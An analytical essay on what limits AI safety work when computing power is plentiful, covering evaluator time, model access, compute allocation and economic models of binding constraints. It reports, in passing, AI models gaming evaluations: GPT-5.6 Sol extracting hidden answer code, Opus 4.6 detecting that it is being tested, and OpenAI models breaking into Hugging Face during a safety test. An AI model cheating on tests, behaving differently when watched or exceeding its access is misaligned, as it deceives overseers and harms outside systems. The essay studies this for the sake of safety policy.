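# Which resources limit AI safety once computing power is plentiful

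## The question, and the argument in four premises

AI safety is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend and keeping them from doing serious harm. It requires computer chips, people who know what to look for, valid tests, access to the systems being tested, and time. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their day, have been adding chips very quickly. If chips stop being the main constraint, something else will limit the amount and quality of safety work. A stronger version of this claim is that the same shortage will also limit how fast AI develops.

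### A release in February 2026

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4.6. The company was not obviously short of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 842,000 to 1.7 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of computing capacity. With a million of them, a company could carry out dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

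The outside testers had much less to work with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's pre-release tests, includes statements from two of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days checking whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, but when asked which of two conversations was a test, the model picked correctly 80% of the time, so it's unclear whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

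Apollo Research, an independent evaluation organisation, received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January. Its staff saw no egregious misbehaviour, but they thought this was weak evidence because the model so often stated that it seemed to be in a test. Better experiments would have taken "a significant amount of time" to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. The release went ahead on 5 February, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

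More chips would not have helped Apollo much, at least directly. It needed experiments that nobody had designed yet, and more days to design them. The missing assessment did not delay the release. Anthropic based its decision on its own evidence, including an automated audit of roughly 2,400 simulated investigations.

The episode is ten months old, and outside testers have since made progress in some places. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes November 2026 agreements under which Apollo will keep a six-person team inside OpenAI for four months. The same month, three outside organizations tested the model behind Anthropic's newest releases before launch, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So the Opus 4.6 case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

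### What compute is and where it goes

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power: specialised chips, together with the data centres and electricity that run them. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sorts a laboratory's use of it into three:

- **Customers.** The laboratory runs finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Engineers call this inference.
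- **Capability research.** The laboratory trains stronger models and runs the experiments that lead to better training methods.
- **Safety research.** The laboratory studies how to make models less likely to cause harm, and tests whether it has succeeded.

All three use the same chips, so it makes sense to speak of general compute. An hour of chip time used for safety tests can't be used to earn revenue or train a new model.

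Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to customers and half to research and training. Research and training had a larger share in 2024. Most of the research half does not go into the final training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI explains that a company at the frontier has many plausible ideas and must use a lot of compute on experiments to learn which of them work at scale. Neither estimate gives a separate figure for safety. Gan's scenario assumes, for the sake of calculation, that safety research gets 5% of compute, capability research 50% and customers 45%.

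### What safety work consists of

Alignment is the attempt to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and much of it happens during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists changes from the mix of data in early training to the grading in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. OpenAI then simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model.

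Developers use evaluations to find out whether a model is aligned and whether it could be dangerous. Researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned. Developers fix the problems they find and test again before deciding whether to release the model. Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, add specialist knowledge and think of tests that the developer's staff may have missed.

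Reading the results takes a good deal of judgement. METR (2026), a third-party evaluator, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not regard either figure as a robust measurement, and running the same tasks many more times would not have settled how to count the cheating.

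Red teaming means attacking a system so that its weaknesses can be fixed before a real attacker finds them. OpenAI distinguishes it from asking experts to probe a model's abilities, since red-teamers go after particular safeguards. One common target is a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and a prompt that gets around this training is called a "jailbreak". The attackers can be people or programs. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, an attacking program reads each answer and changes its approach during the conversation. It gets a fixed number of attempts, and Astra passes only if it withholds harmful help in all of them.

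Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic used it on the problem that stopped Apollo. Its researchers suppressed the internal signals in Opus 4.6 that correspond to being in a test, then checked whether the model's behaviour got worse. They concluded that awareness of testing may have made the model behave modestly better in tests than it would in real use.

Oversight continues while a model is in use. Inside OpenAI, a monitoring system checks everything Astra does with software tools and pages a human who can stop the job. The company runs a similar monitor on its customers' use of tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". This oversight needs chips, and it also needs someone to answer the page who understands what they are looking at.

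### The argument

Everything in that list uses some general compute and some specialised safety inputs: trained evaluators, access to models, valid tests, interpretability tools and human attention. The argument that the specialised inputs will become the limit has four premises.

1. General compute becomes abundant.
2. Safety work needs inputs that general compute cannot replace.
3. Those inputs grow more slowly than the need for them.

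*First conclusion: specialised inputs limit how safe AI is.*

4. Development must wait for safety work.

*Second conclusion: specialised inputs also limit how fast AI develops.*

"Abundant" in premise 1 means that another thousand chips would add very little to safety, even if chips are still limited and cost money. The chips also have to be abundant for the people doing the safety work, and a developer's full data centre does not guarantee that. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside testers often share a single connection to a model and run into its usage cap.

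Premise 2 is the one most open to dispute, because AI models run on chips, and a model that could do an evaluator's job would turn compute into evaluators. It helps to see what a theory without this premise looks like. In Gan's model, safety knowledge S grows at the rate

dS/dt = a · σ(F) · y(s)

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research, y is a function that rises with that share, σ(F) describes how research opportunities vary with the capability F of the best model, and a is the productivity of safety research. Compute is the only input the laboratory gets to choose. Evaluators, access and tests do not appear, so a shortage of them could enter the equation only by making a small, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how large a is. One can read premise 2 as a claim about why a might be low and stay low however many chips a laboratory buys.

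Premise 3 compares how fast the supply of evaluators and their tools grows with how fast the need for them grows. The number of good evaluators could double in a year and still fall behind if the work tripled. The need grows partly because models improve until the tests can no longer measure their progress. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one of Anthropic's main hacking benchmarks, and the company said that its existing set could no longer track progress, so somebody has to build harder ones. If the supply of such people and tools kept up with the need, it would not matter much that they were expensive or hard to find.

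If all three premises are true, the first conclusion follows. The specialised inputs limit AI safety in the sense that a little more of them would make AI safer, while a little more compute would hardly help.

### Why the second conclusion needs premise 4

It is tempting to go straight from "safety work is short of people" to "AI development will slow down". The step does not follow, and Gan's model shows why. Capability in the model grows at the rate

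dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) describes how better models speed up the research that produces their successors. The exponent ε sets how strongly research speed responds to compute (at one half, four times the compute doubles the speed). The equation does not include safety knowledge S.

Suppose a laboratory keeps to its usual division of compute and no regulator intervenes, a path Gan calls "full speed". In this scenario, the laboratory takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, however productive safety research is. Gan uses a 75% chance of irreversible loss of human control over that period. This figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgement rather than an estimate from data. Less productive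 safety research would raise it. In such a world, the first conclusion is true and the second is false.

If a regulator capped the monthly risk of catastrophe, a laboratory that reached the cap would have to slow development and move the freed compute into safety research. Without any protection, the final model in the scenario would pose about 57 times the risk the cap allows. Safety research would have to halve that risk nearly six times, which would take more than 17 months even if it used every chip. If safety research were half as productive, it would take twice as long. A shortage of safety work would therefore lengthen the schedule, but only because the rule makes development wait.

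The release of Opus 4.6 looks more like the case without a rule. A bad finding from Apollo might well have held the model back, but the lack of any finding did not delay its release. Outside testing before release depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, as Axios points out, so a tester who needs another month cannot insist on it. Premise 4 requires the release date to move when testing is unfinished. Setting aside a few days for testing does not satisfy it either, because testers just do as much as fits in that time.

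Something like that sometimes happens. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. The company later tightened its rules for work on Astra and says it paused noncompliant jobs until they met the rules. A law, a company's own policy, or customers who refuse to buy an unchecked product could also force developers to wait. Premise 4 may therefore hold only for some companies or kinds of work.

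If developers wait for safety evaluations, a shortage of evaluators delays AI, and training more of them would speed it up. If developers don't wait, the same shortage means that companies release models on schedule but know less about them, which is worse for anyone worried about safety. We therefore need evidence on whether compute really is abundant for the people who do safety work, whether AI can replace the inputs they lack, whether the supply of those inputs is falling behind the need, and whether anything makes developers wait.

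## What makes an input a binding constraint

The limit on an input is a binding constraint if the input's shadow price is above zero. The shadow price is how much output would rise with one more unit of that input, assuming people make the best use of all their inputs both before and after the increase. For example, if safety checks require compute and expert time, the shadow price of expert time is the number of additional checks that could be completed with one more hour of it.

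In symbols, let K be compute, L expert checking and f(K, L) the output they yield. The producer's problem is

maximise f(K, L), subject to K ≤ K̄ and L ≤ L̄

where the bars mark the amounts available. If Y* is the best output, the shadow price of checking is ∂Y*/∂L̄, the rate at which output rises as the limit on checking loosens. It is zero if the best plan leaves some checking unused. Its unit is output rather than money, so an input can have a shadow price even if nobody buys or sells it.

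An input's shadow price is always relative to a particular output. More of Apollo's time would probably have taught people more about Claude Opus 4.6 without changing its release date, so the shadow price of that time was positive for safety knowledge and about zero for release speed.

The words "as well as they can" matter too. If a safety team runs out of chips because its employer gives most of them to customers, the constraint is the employer's decision about who gets them.

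### A worked example

The simplest case is fixed proportions:

Y = min(K, L)

Each check takes one unit of compute and one unit of expert time. With 10 units of compute (K = 10) and one unit of expert time (L = 1), the team completes one check and leaves nine units of compute unused. Another unit of compute would add nothing, but another unit of expert time would raise output from one check to two, so the shadow price of expert time is one check.

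Real work is rarely that rigid. An evaluator with more chips can repeat a test many times, or have a model sort the transcripts and read only the suspicious ones. Economists allow for this with the constant-elasticity form:

Y = [0.5K^r + 0.5L^r]^(1/r)

The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−r). With an elasticity of 2, a producer minimizing costs raises the ratio of compute to checking by about 2% if checking becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. With an elasticity of zero, the producer uses the two inputs in fixed proportions.

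With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2KL/(K + L). With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and Y = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)². In the table, expert checking stays at L = 1 while compute, K, increases. Each marginal value is the rate at which output rises with a little more of that input.

| Elasticity | Compute K | Output Y | Marginal value of checking | Marginal value of compute |
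|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.33 | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 100 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 0.28 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, raising compute from 1 unit to 10 nearly doubles output, but raising it from 10 to 100 increases output by less than a tenth. Output can never exceed twice its starting level, however much compute is added. With an elasticity of 2, more compute can raise output without limit.

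At K = 100, the marginal value of checking is higher when the elasticity is 2 (2.75) than when it is 0.5 (1.96), because total output is much larger. But 1% more checking raises output by 0.09% when the elasticity is 2 and by 0.99% when it is 0.5. 1% more compute, by contrast, raises output by a larger percentage when the elasticity is 2.

Every input in this formula has a shadow price above zero, so strictly speaking every limit binds. The argument about AI safety depends on checking having a large shadow price and compute a negligible one, as in the third row of the table.

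An elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling's height depends on the exact value. For negative r and L = 1, the ceiling is 2^(−1/r). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same formula for AI research, with compute as the fixed input and AI labour as the unlimited one. The ceiling is 2 times the starting pace at an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1), 4 times at 0.67 (r = −0.5) and 32 times at 0.83 (r = −0.2), so a modest error in the elasticity can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

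### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. It divides production into many tasks. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. The tasks that hold the rest back are "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, though a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

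Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. They base this on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which average 0.3 in one survey of the literature and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in recent studies. In their model, the elasticity between tasks has to be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. The choice of 0.3 is still a judgement, and they used 0.5 two months earlier in the slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026).

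They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern, because the price of a plentiful input falls faster than its quantity rises.

Now suppose that machines become infinitely good at some fixed set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of income and the elasticity is σ, output grows by a factor of

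(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with the paper's value of 0.3. The worked example is a special case of the formula in which compute starts with half the income (s = 0.5) and σ = 0.5, which gives the ceiling of 2.

The result depends heavily on the assumed elasticity, especially when the automated share is large. If AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well, output would rise by just under 20% with an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% with 0.5, and by more than 200% with 0.75.

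Jones and Tonetti accept that a weak link stops mattering once somebody automates it. Their software calculation deliberately holds the set of automated tasks fixed. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. In a simulation where all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, income becomes infinite by about 2060, but only if no essential task has to stay with people.

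*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a reply from March 2026, argues that new ideas improve all tasks generically in Jones and Tonetti's model, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. It also suggests that the model include "digital workers", whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

In the worked example, if the elasticity stays at 0.5 but ten of the hundred units of compute can run a program that checks as well as an expert, unit for unit, then compute falls to 90, checking rises to 11, and output rises from 1.98 to 19.6. Even if those ten units provided only one unit of checking, output would roughly double, to 3.9.

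The argument therefore requires more than a low elasticity of substitution between compute and checking. Laboratories must also be unable to turn compute into checking of the same quality, as premise 2 assumes. Catalini, Hui and Wu model this kind of scarcity, with human verification limiting what people can safely hand to machines.

Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI, since nearly all of them have to be removed before growth takes off, but that the dangers may come sooner. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. The need for safety work can therefore grow quickly while bottlenecks still hold back the wider economy.

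### What is known about AI research

Economists have tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. They usually want to know whether a lack of compute for experiments would hold research back if AI supplied almost unlimited labour. But the elasticity applies in both directions, so if it is below 1, plentiful compute can't make up for scarce researchers either.

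Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Assuming that each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for its research, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between them from how much compute per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make the two inputs easy substitutes.

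They then tried a second version. Useful experiments may have to grow with frontier models, so the relevant input may be the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are needed in fixed proportions. The same 27 observations thus support either easy substitution or almost none, depending on the version.

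The data are also weak on research compute, where they matter most. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for it, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They describe their results as qualitatively stable, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the dividing line of 1, but too close to it to be sure which side is right.

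Later work has not settled the matter. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find mixed evidence and say it is unclear whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

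Forethought expects r to be between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. One of its arguments counts against Whitfill and Wu's second version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

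Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five researchers at leading AI companies considered a 900-fold increase in research labour. The interviewers concluded that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. Five people's expectations about a hypothetical are weak evidence, although these five have direct experience of the work.

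A more direct approach is to vary one input and see whether it replaces the other. *TasteVal* (2026) had an AI researcher, running on Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments. The extra thinking made it 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

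Other researchers assume a value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the elasticity between research tasks below 1 and leaves experimental compute out of the model. The assumption can determine the conclusion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate whether better software could keep speeding up its own improvement. Some of their estimates are above the threshold for this and some are below, but all are below it when they account for limited compute with an elasticity of 1.

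None of these figures is for safety work. Judging whether a model is hiding something is a different task from finding a faster way to train it, and there's no reason to expect the same elasticity. For now, the claim that compute can't replace safety expertise has to rest on what evaluators do in practice.

### Expensive, in short supply, or binding

An expensive input isn't necessarily a binding constraint. A company that can hire as many evaluators as it likes at a high salary is limited by its budget, not by the supply of evaluators. Cunningham and colleagues set out the usual rule that a cost-minimizing company buys each input until the last dollar spent on it adds as much output as the last dollar spent on any other. The rule fails when the supply of evaluators is the limit, because another evaluator would be worth more than the going salary but the company can't find one.

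Economists say there is a shortage when buyers want more of something at the current price than sellers offer. A shortage may have no effect on output. An evaluation group with ten vacancies and a single capped connection to the model would test no more if it filled all ten. Conversely, one more evaluator might make a large difference even after pay has risen enough that no vacancies remain.

Whether an input is a binding constraint also depends on the time frame. If it takes a year to train an evaluator, a shortage of evaluators may be a constraint this year but not next. Substitution gets easier with time too. Forethought notes that long-run estimates of the elasticity of substitution tend to be higher, perhaps because people eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. It argues that with enough AI labour, this reorganisation might take days or weeks.

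Whether a constraint lasts therefore depends on growth rates. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, output is close to 2L once compute is very large, so it grows as fast as expert checking. Premise 3 concerns whether that is fast enough.

The definition is harder to apply in some cases, such as that of an outside evaluator who has staff and chips but no permission to use the model. Permission costs the developer almost nothing and has no market price, but its shadow price is very high because the evaluator can produce nothing without it. The evaluator's rented chips cost money by the hour, yet another thousand of them would add nothing to its output.

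Two inputs can also bind together. Under fixed proportions with K = 1 and L = 1, one more unit of compute adds nothing, and neither does one more unit of checking, so testing one input at a time would reveal no constraint. Yet adding one unit of both doubles output. An evaluation team with five people and five logins is in roughly this position, and a manager who hires a sixth person without buying a sixth login may wrongly conclude that staff were not a constraint.

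### How to recognise one

Shadow prices don't appear in anyone's accounts, so an observer has to look for their effects. Work tends to pile up waiting for whatever is in short supply. A long queue for evaluators suggests that evaluators are a binding constraint, although bad scheduling can also produce a queue. In AI safety, the absence of a queue is weak evidence that nothing is in short supply, because when a developer releases a model before a test is finished, the test is dropped instead of waiting in a queue.

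Rising pay is another sign that an input is a binding constraint. Weak links earn high returns, as Jones and Tonetti put it, while plentiful computers earn a falling share of income. But pay can mislead. An interpretability researcher's salary may go up because companies want the same skills for building stronger models. A public testing body with a fixed salary scale may be badly short of staff and never raise its offer, and some inputs, such as permission to test a model, have no salary.

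Another sign that an input is a binding constraint is that the inputs it complements sit idle or produce output nobody can use. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes how a laboratory could run AI agents for millions of hours and make little progress because its experiments and reviewers couldn't keep up with the agents' output. In a frontier company, however, surplus chips rarely sit idle, because customers and capability researchers will use any that the safety team can't. A busy data centre therefore doesn't show that compute is limiting safety.

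The best evidence that an input is a binding constraint comes from supplying more of it and checking whether results improve. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) did this with AI agents that carry out research and write papers. The researchers reran eight projects on much stronger chips, three times each, with matched budgets. The average score from an automated reviewer did not improve, going from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that the agents' weak experiment design was the limit. The sample is small and automated reviewers tend to be generous, but the experiment directly tests whether more computing power helps.

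Doing the same inside an AI company would cost more. Ho and Whitfill would like companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute, as would Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the much cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The question about doubling both would detect cases where the two inputs bind together.

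Heads of evaluation teams could answer the same three questions about what they would learn before a release. They would need to answer a separate question about whether the release date would move.

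## How far computing power is abundant, and for whom

Abundant compute can mean that the world has many chips, that a given result costs little, or that everyone who wants more compute can get it. In 2026 the supply was large and results were cheap, but many buyers still couldn't get enough. Premise 1 requires the narrower claim that more chips would do little for safety, which depends on who has the chips and what they do with them.

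### Supply and price

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

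Capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. An agent builds up a long record of its work, and the chip must reread that record from memory for each word or part of a word it produces. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that the speed of this step depends mainly on how quickly the chip can move data, so faster memory helps agents even if the chip does arithmetic no faster.

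*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 now will cost $10 to $20 next year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that computation per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years, so most of the saving probably came from more efficient models and software rather than better chips.

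The hourly price of renting a chip has risen. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, found that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. Epoch AI estimated that hourly prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Safety testers benefit less than most users from the falling price of a given level of performance. A business satisfied with last year's quality can switch to a smaller model and pay a fraction of last year's price, but someone testing the newest model has to run that model. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

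### Buyers who can't get enough

CNAS found that in 2026 chip production replaced electric power as the tightest limit on new computing capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, said in late 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. A new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the main memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because earlier booms had left the industry with factories it didn't need. TSMC plans to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, but its customers are still asking for more.

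Memory is also scarce. AI chips use a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory, which needs three to four times as much silicon wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Making more of it for AI therefore leaves less memory for phones and laptops, and some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips already took more than 90% of the high-bandwidth supply that year, so they can't get much more by outbidding other buyers. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

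Anthropic usually books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In 2026 its customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres. For comparison, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

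Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

### How cheaper results can raise demand

Compute stays scarce even though each unit of it accomplishes much more than before. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use a resource more efficiently and end up using more of it in total.

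Suppose better software cuts the compute needed for each result by a factor of c, and the price of a result falls by the same factor. Let η (eta) be the percentage by which demand for results rises when their price falls by 1%. Demand for results then grows by a factor of c^η, and since each result needs only 1/c as much compute, total demand for compute changes by a factor of

c^(η − 1)

Greater efficiency relieves a shortage of chips only if η, the price elasticity of demand for results, is below 1. If efficiency cuts results to a fifth of their price and η is 1.5, people want about 11 times as many of them, and demand for compute more than doubles. If η is 0.5, demand for compute falls by more than half.

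Nobody has measured η well for AI. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, has been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them has grown about 3.4-fold. Some of that demand came from better models rather than lower prices, so these figures don't give a value for η. Epoch AI also warns that it doesn't know how large the models behind the demand are, and serving a small model takes far less compute than serving a large one.

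When demand grows faster than supply, the price of a chip-hour rises until some buyers give up, usually those with the least money first. That is how rental prices could rise by 30% while the industry was installing chips at a record rate.

The shortage is also worse for work that involves long inputs. In May, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's latest generation of chips could serve the whole world's traffic with a large open model if requests were short. With very long inputs, the same chips would produce only about a fortieth as much text and would struggle to meet the potential demand from coding agents. Safety tests in which an agent works through a long task also need capacity for long inputs.

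### Who has the chips

At the end of 2025, the five leading AI developers were using a total of about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, based on the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. OpenAI was using the most, at about 1.7 million, with Google DeepMind close behind. Perhaps 16 million were in operation worldwide, so the five were using less than 40%. The rest had other uses, such as running smaller developers' models and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

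The leaders' share will probably grow. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20% of the world's compute kept outgrowing the total at that rate, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The remaining fifth would still be about 60 times what everyone else uses today, but only if the total kept tripling every year, which Epoch AI does not consider guaranteed.

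### What safety gets

OpenAI made the best-known promise about how much compute would go to safety. In July 2023 it said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up the Superalignment team to lead this work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised amount and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

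The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that would be about 21,000, or just over 1% of what OpenAI was using two years later. The comparison is rough, since "secured" may have included chips on order.

More recently, Anthropic reported that it devoted 6% of its research and development compute to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research and development was 12%, which may mean that safety teams rely more heavily on AI labour than their colleagues do. These figures cover one week at one company, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic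 gave no figure for safety spending but told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff.

Companies use only part of their compute for research and development. If Anthropic uses half of its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, about 3% of the total goes to safety. That is a little below the 5% in Gan's scenario and far below the 25% minimum given as an example in one of the AI Futures Project's proposals. Still, 3% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is about 36,000 H100 equivalents.

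It is hard to say more about the other companies. Cunningham and colleagues consider how laboratories divide their research spending between people, data and compute to be one of the biggest unknowns in the economics of AI, and safety's share of that spending is an even finer detail.

### Researchers outside the companies

The National AI Research Resource is a US public programme that provides computing power to researchers who can't afford commercial rates. Congress approved $30 million to continue it through fiscal year 2026. CNAS compares this with the roughly $690 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to invest that year, which is about $23,000 for every dollar Congress approved.

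The programme's whole $30 million budget would rent fewer than 2,000 H100 equivalents for a year, at a rough estimate of $16,000 each. That estimate is based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it had perhaps a million H100 equivalents on average. The programme could therefore rent about a twentieth of the computing power estimated for Anthropic's safety work, and it has to serve every field of AI research as well as scientists who use AI in their own subjects. The calculation leaves out any computing time that companies donate.

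Higher rental prices make this worse. If the price of a chip-hour rises by 30%, a fixed grant buys 23% fewer chip-hours. CNAS expects well-funded companies to absorb the increase and warns that academics may not be able to.

Some outside safety testers need few chips of their own, because the developer runs the model and gives them access for free or for a fee. Usage caps and the cost of running tests, both set by the developer, can still limit their work.

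### Scarce, or allocated elsewhere

The amount of compute for safety inside a frontier company depends mainly on how the company allocates what it has. Anthropic could double safety's share by giving it about another 3% of the company's compute, without waiting for TSMC to add capacity. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and if its computing capacity grows at the same rate, it will add 3% in roughly eight days.

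The general scarcity does make the decision more expensive, because customers are waiting for the same chips. Sales also bring in more relative to computing costs than they used to. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Its long-term contracts give it another reason to sell computing power, since it has to earn enough to pay for them.

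Scarcity affects universities and nonprofits more directly, because it raises the price they pay. But more chips would help them only if prices fell, and richer buyers may take most of the new supply if demand keeps growing as it has. A larger public budget would help sooner. Doubling the American programme would cost another $30 million, which is very little compared with what the industry spends.

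If safety work lacked compute because the world had too few chips, premise 1 would be false for now, and fixing the shortage would require factories that take years to build. If the cause is allocation, a company or a legislature could fix it much faster, and safety researchers could have abundant compute even while customers still faced usage limits. The specialised inputs would be the main limit on safety work only once researchers had that compute.

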